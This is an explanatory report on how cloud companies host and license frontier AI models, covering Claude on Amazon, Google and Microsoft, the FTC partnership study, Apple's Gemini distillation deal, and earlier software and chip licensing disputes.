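By July 2026, Microsoft had begun sending requests from some app features to its own MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, as Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*. The Decoder names GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook among the affected products. In September, however, Laurent described the MAI models as running alongside the OpenAI and Anthropic models in Copilot rather than replacing them.

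This division of work is sensible because suggesting a formula in Excel doesn't require the most capable model, and a small model can do it faster and more cheaply. Since the April amendment, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share when it resells OpenAI's models, so replacing one with its own probably saves mainly computing power. Replacing Claude may save more, because Microsoft presumably pays Anthropic according to use.

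Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI accounted for about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026. Most of that is probably payment for computing power, which OpenAI will owe no matter which model Microsoft uses in products like Excel. Better MAI models therefore do little to protect Microsoft if OpenAI can't pay for the Azure services it has ordered.

Microsoft's own models could reduce what it earns from OpenAI. Suppose MAI Code 2 wins a customer who would otherwise have paid OpenAI $100. Microsoft gains the $100 but loses its share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly $20, and some of what OpenAI would have spent on Azure to serve that customer. As a shareholder, it also loses part of any profit OpenAI would have made. Microsoft still comes out ahead in most such cases, but by less than a competitor with no ties to OpenAI would.

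Microsoft has no model of its own that matches OpenAI's best on the hardest general tasks. It has six years left on its OpenAI licence to build one, and it can use Anthropic's models as an alternative in the meantime.

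## Claude on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic owns the Claude models that Microsoft sells alongside its own. In May 2026, Anthropic described Claude as the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) available on all three of the world's largest clouds (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon's Nova, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's MAI models all compete with Claude. None of the three companies has announced a licence to Claude like Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models, which runs until 2032.

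Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Rijo puts total revenue for that half-year at $16.3 billion, so the marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion.

Anthropic can keep control of Claude's weights when it only rents a cloud company's machines to train new models or run its own API. But a cloud company that sells Claude as part of its own service may run the model itself, in which case its systems must be able to load the weights.

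### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon itself runs Claude in Bedrock. AWS explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it keeps a separate "model deployment account" for each lab, which is a walled-off part of Amazon's cloud with its own permissions. A customer's request travels over Amazon's network to the copy of Claude in that account, and the answer comes back the same way. Anthropic supplies the weights but can't enter the account, so it can't log in to the machines that use them. To withdraw a model from Bedrock, it would presumably have to ask Amazon.

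Amazon used to call these "escrow" accounts. A 2024 answer to the AWS re:Post question *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible* quotes documentation saying that labs uploaded their models to an escrow account and Bedrock had permission to call them. An escrow agent is normally a neutral third party, but Amazon sells Bedrock and makes competing models.

The latest Claude models run on a newer Bedrock system called Mantle, according to AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes it as a system in which no Amazon employee can see customers' data. The parts that handle model weights use signed attestation. When a machine starts, a security chip records a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the record, so other systems can check it before trusting the machine. If someone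 had altered the software to send the weights elsewhere, the fingerprint would not match the expected one.

This protects Claude's weights better from a dishonest engineer than from Amazon itself. Amazon writes the software and decides which fingerprints are valid, so it could approve a version that exports the weights. To rule that out, Anthropic or another outsider would need to approve each version as well.

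Amazon's systems have to read Claude's weights to run it, and have to copy them because one copy can't serve all of Bedrock's customers. The systems can also change the weights. When a customer fine-tunes a model in Bedrock, AWS makes a private copy of the model for that customer. Amazon began offering fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, in 2024. Amazon hasn't disclosed whether it may fine-tune Claude for its own products, such as its voice assistant Alexa, which reportedly uses Claude.

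Amazon also does some of the monitoring that a lab does when it runs its own API. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon keeps all requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and the answers, for up to 30 days to check them automatically for misuse. A later version of the page adds that AWS doesn't share these records with the labs. The records would be useful for distilling Claude into Nova, but Amazon promises not to train models on Bedrock customers' data.

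Bedrock can pass customers' data to the lab under a setting described in AWS's *Data retention*. Some models are available only with that setting, so Amazon can change what a lab sees from one model to the next.

### Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry

Google sells Claude through Vertex AI, its equivalent of Amazon's Bedrock. Customers send requests to Google's service and never receive the model, so Google presumably runs the machines and holds the weights on them. Much less is public about which Google employees or systems can access the weights.

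Anthropic's weights would probably be in Google's data centres even if Google didn't sell Claude, because Anthropic uses TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. In early 2025 developers could use TPUs only through Google's cloud. Anthropic has since begun leasing equipment from Broadcom, which supplies TPU capacity together with Google, and that equipment doesn't have to be in a Google data centre.

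Microsoft added Claude to Foundry, its model catalogue, in November 2025. Anthropic's developer documentation from that time described a commercial integration in which Microsoft handled access and billing while Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic rents much of that infrastructure, so a customer who bought Claude from Microsoft could be served from an Amazon or Google data centre. Anthropic has since agreed to buy a great deal of computing power from Microsoft, so copies of Claude are probably on Microsoft's machines by now, though Anthropic could be running them as a tenant.

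| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs Claude | Amazon | Google, presumably | Anthropic, as of November 2025 |
| Where the weights are | In Amazon accounts that Anthropic can't enter | On Google's machines, presumably | On machines that Anthropic controls, as of November 2025 |
| Whether the partner's staff can read or copy the weights | Amazon's design is meant to prevent it | Unclear | Not through Foundry under the 2025 arrangement |
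| Whether the partner can fine-tune Claude | Yes, for customers and only some models | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX in two large data centres, Colossus 1 and 2. SpaceX owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude. Renting out the chips gives SpaceX no right to use Claude, but any copies of the model that Anthropic runs there are on a direct competitor's premises.

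### How the FTC studied the partnerships

The cloud companies' documentation is mainly for customers, so it covers privacy in detail but has little on rights between the companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained the contracts. Its report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the best official account of what such partners may learn from a lab.

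Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions without suspecting a specific violation. In January 2024 it sent orders to Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had to provide their agreements, including side letters, and explain why they made them. The FTC also asked how much each partner influenced the other's products, prices and hiring, and requested internal studies of the deals' effect on competition. The companies answered until September 2024, and FTC staff added public information up to January 2025.

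The study covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. It dates from before Microsoft began selling Claude, and the companies have since changed several of the agreements. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

They also combined or anonymised most findings, typically writing that "at least one" partnership has a term without naming the companies. There are only three partnerships and two involve Anthropic, so readers can still narrow down which companies some findings apply to.

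### What the cloud companies could learn

The FTC staff found that "multiple partnerships" gave cloud companies access to some of the labs' core technologies, sometimes with rights to test or commercialise them. They counted models, training methods and source code as core technologies. If "multiple" means at least two of the three partnerships, then Amazon, Google or both had some access to Anthropic's technology. That access could be as limited as permission to sell Claude, or could include training methods.

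Other passages suggest that some partners learned a good deal. Documents described direct access to specifications of advanced models, to development methods, and to procedures for testing and deploying models. Early in one partnership, a cloud company listed sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights" as a possible collaboration. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a language model learns from huge amounts of text. The staff call the sharing a potential collaboration, so it may never have happened.

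At least one partnership allowed employees of one company to work inside the other, and a company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about intellectual property and technology. The FTC doesn't name the partnership. The description matches Microsoft's right to place staff at OpenAI, but Amazon or Google could have had a similar right at Anthropic.

At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, expecting this to speed up its development work. Microsoft is again the most likely candidate, because it trained its Phi models on OpenAI's outputs. If the company was Amazon or Google, it planned to use Claude to improve a direct competitor to Claude. Another cloud company was interested in getting its partner's data directly.

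The cloud companies discussed such motives openly in their internal documents. One company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another wrote that by working with the lab it could "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing" models. Another document records executives agreeing that it made no sense to pay for generative AI both through the partner and in-house. A company with this last view would have less use for a lab's training methods than one building a rival model.

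Partners could also see how the lab's business was doing. At least one cloud company received weekly figures on revenue trends, as well as customer numbers for the lab's own API, which a supplier of computing power wouldn't normally get. It could use these to learn which kinds of model customers wanted before deciding what to build. Even without a partnership, any cloud company that sells several labs' models sees which of them its customers use, and this affects Anthropic on all three clouds.

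The cloud companies received some information because they design chips. Anthropic publicly described working with Amazon's chip designers on future generations of Trainium. To design a chip that suits Claude, they need to know what training and running Claude require of the hardware, so the work can reveal something about the model even if Anthropic doesn't share the weights. One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs.

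The FTC staff reported that one company that answered the agency's orders described a danger of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. According to another document, a lab still felt a "competitive threat" from its partner.

### Equal treatment on every cloud

At least one partnership required the lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those on its own API. The lab couldn't release a new model on its API first, or use a substantially better model there to attract customers. A cloud company that wanted such terms asked for equal treatment on release dates, features, prices, marketing and what the lab's salespeople earned for selling through each channel. It called simultaneous release its "core ask".

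The staff also mention terms that require equal treatment with other cloud partners. These make most sense for Anthropic, since OpenAI was selling through only one large cloud, Microsoft's, in 2024. If Amazon and Google both have such a term, Anthropic can't easily give one of them early access to a new Claude model. Such terms would also make it harder for either company to demand exclusivity. But they only let a cloud company sell access to the newest model at the same time as its competitors, and give it no claim on the methods behind the model.

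### What the FTC withheld and what the commissioners disputed

The staff redacted company names, document numbers, the size of discounts, much of the detail on how partners share revenue and, in places, whole sentences. They report that one partnership gave the cloud company a say in something, but they redacted what it was. Readers therefore can't tell whether it was a minor marketing matter or an important decision about new models.

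In a blog post published with the study, FTC staff listed questions they had not answered, including how cloud companies share information among the teams that develop AI, manage investments and run the cloud. This matters for Claude because an engineer on Amazon's Bedrock may need to know how to run it efficiently, and the team building Amazon's Nova models would also want that information. A contract can forbid the engineer to share it, but the FTC has not published any such term.

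Two Republican commissioners supported only part of the study. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, which Andrew Ferguson joined, wrote that the study described these partnerships in more detail than had been available. She dissented from Section 5, where the staff discuss possible effects on competition and warn that cloud companies could use what they learn from a lab to build competing products.

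Holyoak did not dissent from the section on contract terms, which contains the findings on models, methods and staff, but she wrote that she did not agree with everything in the study. She shared concerns Ferguson set out separately, and suggested future work might look at whether contracts between AI companies include terms that restrict free speech.

### The British decisions

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether some of these partnerships counted as mergers. The FTC noted that by January 2025 the CMA had closed its inquiries into both of Anthropic's partnerships and into Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection AI.

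In September 2024 the CMA found that the merger rules did not apply to Amazon's deal with Anthropic, because Anthropic's British sales and the two companies' combined market share were too small. That November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, meaning enough to affect Anthropic's commercial policy. Neither decision establishes what Amazon or Google may do with Claude's weights.

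The CMA's Inflection decision is more informative about licences. Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including Mustafa Suleyman, and taken a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property. The CMA concluded that this could count as a merger even though Inflection remained a separate company. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

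Selling Claude through a cloud is very different, because Anthropic keeps its staff and continues to develop its models. But the decision suggests that a licence can matter to competition authorities when the people who know how to use the technology move with it. The CMA examined control more closely in its March 2025 decision on OpenAI. It accepted that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but found that Microsoft had not gained control.

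### What Anthropic's share filing adds

The FTC's information on Anthropic ends in 2024. Anthropic filed for a share sale in October 2026, and its third amendment to that filing, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated November 17.

The exhibits include no licence for Claude, which is a little surprising because cloud marketplaces bring in almost half of Anthropic's revenue. US rules generally let a company leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless it depends substantially on them. Anthropic may have concluded that it doesn't depend substantially on any single cloud, because the sales are spread over three. Some licence terms could also be in the financing agreements it did file.

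Those agreements also have omissions, and Rijo found that each is marked with three asterisks in square brackets. Besides chip prices and Google's revenue targets, the missing items include the amounts of computing capacity that trigger Amazon's funding and several prices at which investments convert into shares. These affect how much money Anthropic gets and when. None of the omissions Rijo describes concerns access to Claude.

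The filing is clearer about the limits on partners' power as shareholders. Anthropic says its Class N shares, which generally carry no votes, belong mainly to "strategic business partners". A company organised by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12%, according to Rijo.

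Neither Amazon nor Google can therefore use votes to demand Claude's weights or to block Anthropic's deals with the other. Microsoft had more power at OpenAI, where it could veto major decisions such as mergers. A partner without votes could still negotiate a veto into its contract.

Under another term in the exhibits, Anthropic will give its staff special voting shares, which they lose if they join a competitor. Because these shares carry no right to profits, an engineer who leaves for a competitor loses some influence but no money. If Google counts as a competitor, the term might slightly discourage someone from taking Anthropic's know-how there. It would not affect know-how that Google's own staff acquire while working with Anthropic.

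Partners' filings may not fill these gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 with its partners' filings from that year. It counted 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts, but both sides named each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Google and Microsoft are not on that list.

### If a partnership ended

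If Anthropic ended its agreement with Amazon to sell Claude through Bedrock, Amazon would still have the weights, in accounts that Anthropic can't enter, and all the software it needs to run them. It could physically keep running Claude indefinitely. But no public document gives it the right to do so, and Anthropic could sue for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets.

The contract probably gives customers some time to move to another model, because businesses would hesitate to build on a service that could end without notice. Amazon would then have to delete its copies. This should include customers' private fine-tuned versions, since these consist largely of Anthropic's weights. A hospital that had spent months adapting Claude could keep its training examples but might have to start again with another model. The companies have not disclosed how long any such period would last or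 how Anthropic could check the deletion.

Google appears to run Claude on Vertex AI, and if so, it would be in much the same position as Amazon. Microsoft could do less under the November 2025 arrangement, because Anthropic could stop answering requests from Foundry. If Microsoft has since begun to run Claude itself, it would hold a usable copy, as Amazon does.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have no known right to build a successor to Claude from Anthropic's weights or code. They could still use what their engineers had lawfully learned, within the limits of their confidentiality terms. A partner that had trained its own model on Claude's outputs with Anthropic's permission might also be able to keep that model. The FTC's anonymised findings don't show whether Anthropic ever gave such permission.

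A complete break would be expensive for Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company has promised the three clouds at least $276 billion for computing power, whether or not it uses the capacity. Ending Amazon's sales of Claude through Bedrock wouldn't by itself end that commitment, and Anthropic might still have to train the next version in Amazon's data centres.

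## Gemini in Apple's data centres

Apple reportedly has a copy of Google's Gemini in its own data centres and permission to train its own models on it. None of the companies that sell Claude has announced permission to train its own models on Claude.

Apple already made its own models. Its technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes one with about 3 billion weights for phones and a larger one for servers. But Apple had long promised a much better version of Siri, its voice assistant, and went to Google for help with it.

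### What the companies announced

In a joint statement on January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" in which the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). These models run Apple's AI features, called Apple Intelligence. The features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see users' requests.

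The statement doesn't mention a licence, the ownership of the new models or an end date. Fortune (2026) listed the price and the duration among the unanswered questions. When an analyst asked later that month about sharing revenue with Google, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said Apple was "not releasing the details", according to a Six Colors transcript (2026). He also said Apple would independently "continue to do some of our own stuff". An unnamed source told reporters that the deal was not exclusive, according to TechBriefly (2026).

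### A licence or a cloud contract

Press reports differ on what Apple bought. Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) described a yearly payment of about $1 billion for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. In January the Financial Times reported, citing a person familiar with the agreement, that it would be a cloud computing contract and could bring Google several billion dollars over time. DeepLearning.AI's *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* summarised this as a cloud contract "rather than a license". The Financial Times sentence quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features* does not contrast the contract with a license.

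Both accounts are probably right. A cloud contract can include a licence, and Apple would need Google's permission to copy Gemini onto its own machines whatever the contract is called. The prices are also compatible, since Gene Munster, an investor, valued the contract at $5 billion, which equals $1 billion a year for five years. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, supported the cloud account in the *Q4 earnings call* when he described Google as Apple's "preferred Cloud provider".

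Cloud customers usually pay for what they use. Under such a contract, Google would earn money when Apple rented its machines but nothing when an iPhone ran a distilled model by itself, so Google had good reason to also ask for a fixed fee or minimum spending.

### The report of "complete access"

In March, The Information's *Apple Can ‘Distill’ Google’s Big Gemini Model* (2026) reported that Apple had "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities" and could use it to produce smaller models for particular tasks or for its devices. The report relied on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. The Information had already reported that Apple could fine-tune a version of Gemini.

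Gruber (2026), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, found the report unsurprising. Apple had the right to run Gemini-based models in its own data centres, so the deal clearly went further than putting Apple's name on a Google service. Apple therefore probably has custody of something derived from Gemini. The evidence that it has the full model is weaker, because the January statement would also be true if Apple held only smaller versions.

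The phrase "complete access" is vague too. According to 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes*, The Information also reported that Apple's models can learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations. To train models this way, Apple's engineers must be able to read the values Gemini computes as it runs, which they couldn't do with a copy they could only run, not inspect. They wouldn't need Google's training code or data, and The Information's account doesn't mention either.

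### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The simplest way to distil Gemini is to give it a task, collect its answer and an outline of its reasoning, and train a smaller model on both. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) describes Apple doing this. An API customer can do something similar, although labs often hide or shorten the reasoning.

With the weights, Apple can also train the student model on the probability that Gemini gives to every possible next word. Suppose the text is "The soup was too", and only four words could come next. The student's first guesses are poor. Each training step changes the student's score for each word by the gap between Gemini's probability and the student's, then converts the scores back into probabilities.

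| Next word | Teacher | Student at the start | After one step with all the teacher's probabilities | After one step with only the answer "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 60% | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| salty | 30% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| thin | 9% | 30% | 24% | 18% |
| loud | 1% | 20% | 16% | 14% |

The teacher considers "salty" a good choice. A student that sees all the probabilities has a target of 30% for "salty", so its score for the word goes up by 0.20. A student that sees only the answer "hot" has a target of 100% for "hot" and 0% for everything else. Its score for "salty" goes down by 0.10, which is the wrong direction. With more steps on that single answer, it would become almost certain of "hot", while the other student would settle near the teacher's four figures. (Real training changes the weights that produce the scores, and the vocabulary has many thousands of entries.)

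An API customer can estimate the teacher's probabilities by sending the same text many times. In 100 answers, "salty" would come up about 30 times, but "loud" would have a 37% chance of never appearing. Apple gets all four probabilities from running the model once. Apple's advantage grows with the length of the answer, because the model makes a choice like this for every word.

Full access also lets Apple train the student on the calculations Gemini makes before it produces probabilities. Gemini passes text through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers representing a word into new ones. In a middle layer, those numbers might represent that the sentence is a complaint about food, before the model has selected a word. Apple can record these numbers and train the student's layers to produce similar ones, usually with a small conversion because the student's lists of numbers are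 shorter. This gives the student some guidance on how to work out an answer, as well as on what the answer should be.

Apple could go further and let the student write its own answers while Gemini gives its probabilities at each word. That would train the student to recover from its own mistakes, which rarely appear in text that Gemini wrote.

The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* overstates how closely Apple's smaller models can match Gemini when it says they can give the same answers and reach them in the same way. If Apple trains them from the 1.2-trillion-parameter model that Bloomberg described, that model is 400 times the size of a 3-billion-parameter one, which is too small to hold everything the larger model has learned. The smaller model can also pick up habits that Apple doesn't want. 9to5Mac reported that, according to The Information's source, the process can be tricky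 because Apple's goals for Siri don't always match Gemini's strengths.

### What Apple released in 2026

On June 8, Apple (2026) introduced five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Amar Subramanya, an Apple vice-president for AI, told reporters that four of them were trained on proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

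| Model | Main use | Where it runs | What Apple said about Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core (3 billion parameters) | Everyday text features | Apple devices | Refined using Gemini's outputs |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion) | Speech and dictation | Apple's most capable devices | Refined using Gemini's outputs |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Most server requests | Apple's servers | Refined using Gemini's outputs |
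| ADM 3 Cloud | Making and editing images | Apple's servers | Refined using Gemini's outputs |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and using tools | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Quality "similar to Gemini frontier models" |

Subramanya's remark confirms the most important part of The Information's report, that Apple trains its own models on Gemini. It doesn't confirm the rest, because "outputs" could mean ordinary text, which Apple could have got without holding the weights.

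It is less clear whether Cloud Pro is based on Gemini. AppleInsider reported that the new models are purely Apple's technology, but Stan (2026) wrote in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that Siri runs on a custom Gemini model. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, as saying "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers". His statement would still be true if Google had made a version of Gemini for Apple alone.

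Apple's technical post on the five models mentions neither Gemini nor distillation. It says all the models "shared a common initial foundation" and that Apple greatly expanded pretraining on Google's TPUs. This suggests Apple did much of the training itself, but Apple doesn't say whether Google contributed to the foundation. Cloud Pro could be a modified Gemini or a large Apple model that learned from it.

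Apple's human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to Apple's 2025 server model on 64.7% of text prompts and the older model on 8.7%. For the small phone model, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%. Apple also changed the server model's design and used more computing power, so it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from Gemini.

In January, Private Cloud Compute used only Apple's own data centres, but with Cloud Pro, Apple's most demanding AI tasks now go to Google's. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps "complete control" of the software there, and that its devices will trust only software it has approved. Google therefore can't substitute its own program and still receive requests from iPhones, but it owns the machines and could stop providing them. Apple's own servers still run alongside Google's, and the companies haven't disclosed how much capacity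 Apple has reserved, according to InfoQ (2026).

Apple released its annual software updates on September 14 and extended the new Siri to more languages on October 26, according to Apple's newsroom. In June, Apple had said that the new Siri would not initially be available on iPhones in the European Union, or at all in China while the company dealt with regulators.

### What Apple would keep if the agreement ended

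If Apple has a copy of Gemini, it could physically keep running it without Google after the deal ended. But it would almost certainly have to stop, since Google would be very unlikely to let a former customer use its most valuable model for free. The copy would also go out of date, and a 2026 model would be of limited use as a teacher for one trained in 2029.

The distilled models are harder to take back, because copies are on customers' phones and computers. Apple told investors in January that it had more than 2.5 billion active devices. Only recent ones can run the new models, but that is probably still hundreds of millions. Apple could remove the models through a software update, but this would break features that customers had paid for, and some people never install updates. Apple would have been careless to agree to this, so it probably has a lasting right to the models it has already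 released, perhaps with a ban on using them to train new ones.

Such a ban would matter because a model trained on Gemini's answers could be used to train later models. Suppose the agreement ended in 2029 and Apple used AFM 3 Cloud to write training answers for a 2030 model. The new model would pick up some of what AFM 3 Cloud had learned from Gemini, even though Apple had never trained it on Gemini's answers directly. Google would find this difficult to detect. If the contract covered every model that had learned from Gemini even indirectly, Apple might never be free of Google's claims. Microsoft avoided this problem with OpenAI by training MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation.

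Apple would have a more immediate problem with Cloud Pro. If Cloud Pro is Apple's own model, Apple would need to rent or buy other Nvidia chips, which would be expensive but possible. If its weights started as Gemini's, Apple would probably have to replace the model itself, which handles Siri's hardest requests.

Apple's engineers would keep what they had learned, subject to any promise of confidentiality. They would know which tasks a small model can learn from a large one, how to prepare the examples and how to fit the resulting model on a phone. They could use this knowledge with another teacher model, including a large model of Apple's own. Apple may have planned for that from the start. Babu, writing for Reuters, cited a Bloomberg report that Apple intended to use Gemini only until its own systems were ready.

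### Distillation without permission

The Decoder wrote that Apple is paying for what Chinese AI companies are "allegedly doing in secret". US labs accuse some of these companies of training their own models on answers collected from American models, against the labs' terms of use. Apple's training method is much the same, but Apple and these companies differ in what they can see of the US models and what they have agreed to.

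A company without permission has to work through an API or an app, so it usually gets only text. A student model can still learn a great deal from text alone, especially from worked solutions in mathematics and programming, where the company can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. The company also has to pay for each answer or find a way around the charge, and it may need many accounts, because the lab can limit requests and block a customer who appears to be harvesting answers. Apple is limited only by how many machines it can spare, unless the contract sets another limit.

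Accusations of this kind are hard to prove from outside. A lab can see suspicious patterns in the requests it receives, but not what the customer did with the answers. A resemblance between two models is weak evidence, since a developer can train on AI-written text by accident, as Microsoft probably did. Google has less need to guess about Apple, because Apple openly says it uses Gemini's outputs and Google could have negotiated a right to inspect Apple's records.

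Google also has better legal remedies against Apple than a lab has against an unauthorised distiller. Apple signed a negotiated contract and depends on Google for servers and new models. A lab that catches a distiller can close the distiller's accounts, but Henderson and Lemley argue that many of the lab's standard terms may be unenforceable, and suing a company in China would be harder still. The distiller would also keep its student model, which isn't held under a licence that could expire.

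## Four earlier licensing disputes and what they decided

No court appears to have ruled yet on what a partner may do with a lab's model. But four earlier disputes over software and chip licences tested terms that matter in AI contracts. They concerned later versions of a product, withheld technology, a licensee's right to modify what it receives, and a change of owner.

### Apple v. Microsoft: later versions

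When Microsoft introduced Windows in 1985, Apple thought the windows, icons and menus looked too much like those on its Lisa and Macintosh computers. The companies settled that November. Microsoft acknowledged that the "visual displays" in Windows 1.0 and five other programs derived from Apple's. Apple gave Microsoft a free licence "to use these derivative works in present and future software programs". In return, Apple could use any new displays that Microsoft created for Windows over the next five years. Microsoft also promised to delay its Excel spreadsheet for IBM-compatible computers and to improve Word for the Macintosh.

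Windows 1.0 arranged open windows side by side. Windows 2.03 let them overlap, as on the Macintosh, and let users put icons anywhere on the screen. Apple sued in 1988, arguing that it had licensed Windows 1.0 only as a whole and that Microsoft could not use the pieces to build something more like a Macintosh. Microsoft argued that the licence also covered improved versions of Windows.

In *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp.*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in March 1989 that Microsoft could put the old displays into new programs but could not add whatever displays it liked. Microsoft had shown that a programmer could produce the disputed displays with Windows 1.0. The judge answered that accepting this argument would give Microsoft a licence limited only by "the ingenuity and skill of programmers".

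The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Apple's view too, in its second *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp.* ruling in July 1989. Apple had listed 189 similarities between its displays and those of Windows 2.03 and NewWave, a Hewlett-Packard program that ran with Windows. Microsoft traced 178 of them to Windows 1.0. After comparing the two versions of Windows, the judge found that the licence covered almost everything except the overlapping windows and some changes to the icons.

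The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld these rulings in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp.* (1994). The unlicensed elements were mainly ideas that anyone may use, such as overlapping windows, or obvious ways of expressing those ideas. Apple could therefore win only if the two interfaces as a whole were virtually identical. It had chosen not to argue that they were, so it lost.

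The negotiations had hurt Apple's case. Apple's first draft had excluded any "appearance, look, feel, visual feature or operation" not already in Windows, and Microsoft had refused. One of Apple's lawyers noted that Microsoft's counter-draft was "broader than we intend", but Apple signed a very similar text. The trial judge gave little weight to what executives later said they had meant. Apple also alleged that Microsoft had promised during the talks not to make Windows look more like the Macintosh. The written agreement stated that it was complete, so the courts would not add an unwritten promise.

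The 1985 agreement contains two kinds of licence that labs also use. Microsoft could use "these" displays, a fixed set, for as long as it liked, while Apple could use "any new" displays for five years. The GPT-3 licence that OpenAI announced in September 2020 resembled the first because it covered one model. The current licence, to models and products through 2032, resembles the second. It clearly covers later models, but the companies could still disagree about whether something new counts as either a model or a product. If they went to court over the software on OpenAI's planned device, for example, the drafts they exchanged in 2025 could matter more than their executives' testimony.

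Apple's loss to Microsoft over overlapping windows should also worry labs. Microsoft had no licence for them and didn't need one, because copyright doesn't protect ideas. A lab that leaves something out of a licence can stop its partner from using it only if the partner has promised not to or the lab has some other right, such as a trade secret.

### AMD v. Intel: withheld technology

In the early 1980s, computer makers liked to have two suppliers for each chip, so chip designers often licensed a competitor as a "second source". Intel wanted AMD to be the second source for its 8086 processor. AMD would have to give up an alliance with another chip maker, Zilog, so it wanted to be sure of getting the 8086's successors too.

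According to the Supreme Court of California's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp.* (1994), AMD and Intel signed a ten-year technology exchange agreement in February 1982. Each could offer its chips to the other. A company that accepted a chip would pay a royalty and receive the licences and technical information needed to make it. The chip's developer would also earn the right to make one of the other company's products. A formula based on size and complexity set each chip's value in the exchange.

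In mid-1984 Intel decided to be the only maker of its next major processor, the 80386. It would accept no more AMD products, so that AMD could not earn the rights to the new chip. It would also keep the decision secret. An internal memo from that October advised managers to "Assure AMD they are our primary source". Intel feared that customers would be slower to adopt the 80386 if they knew it would have a single supplier. It also didn't want AMD to team up with a competitor such as Hitachi. AMD kept believing for about two years that the agreement had a future.

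AMD demanded arbitration in 1987. The arbitrator, a retired judge, held 355 days of hearings over four and a half years. He found that Intel did not have to accept any particular AMD chip, so AMD had no right to the 80386. But he also found that Intel had to either negotiate in good faith or end the agreement openly, and that it had done neither.

The arbitrator also blamed AMD for waiting. By mid-1985 AMD had realized that Intel would not accept its chips. In July 1986 it could have started to reverse-engineer the 80386 (study the finished chip to learn how to make an equivalent), but its version, the Am386, didn't appear until March 1991. He therefore refused to award the $268 million in profits that AMD said it had lost. He awarded AMD $1 for Intel's bad faith.

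The arbitrator also gave AMD something much more valuable than the dollar, a permanent, royalty-free licence to any Intel patents, copyrights and trade secrets contained in the Am386. Intel was suing AMD over that chip, and he wanted to give AMD a complete defence. He did not decide whether the Am386 contained anything of Intel's. He also extended some older licences by two years, the length of time Intel had misled AMD.

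Intel objected that AMD had never earned these rights under the agreement. A lower appeal court agreed and struck them out, but the California Supreme Court restored them by four votes to three. The majority held that an arbitrator's remedy must have a "rational relationship" to the contract and the breach, but doesn't have to be something the contract would have given the injured party. Stern (2025), in *Limits on arbitral remedies under the CAA and FAA*, still traces California's test to this case.

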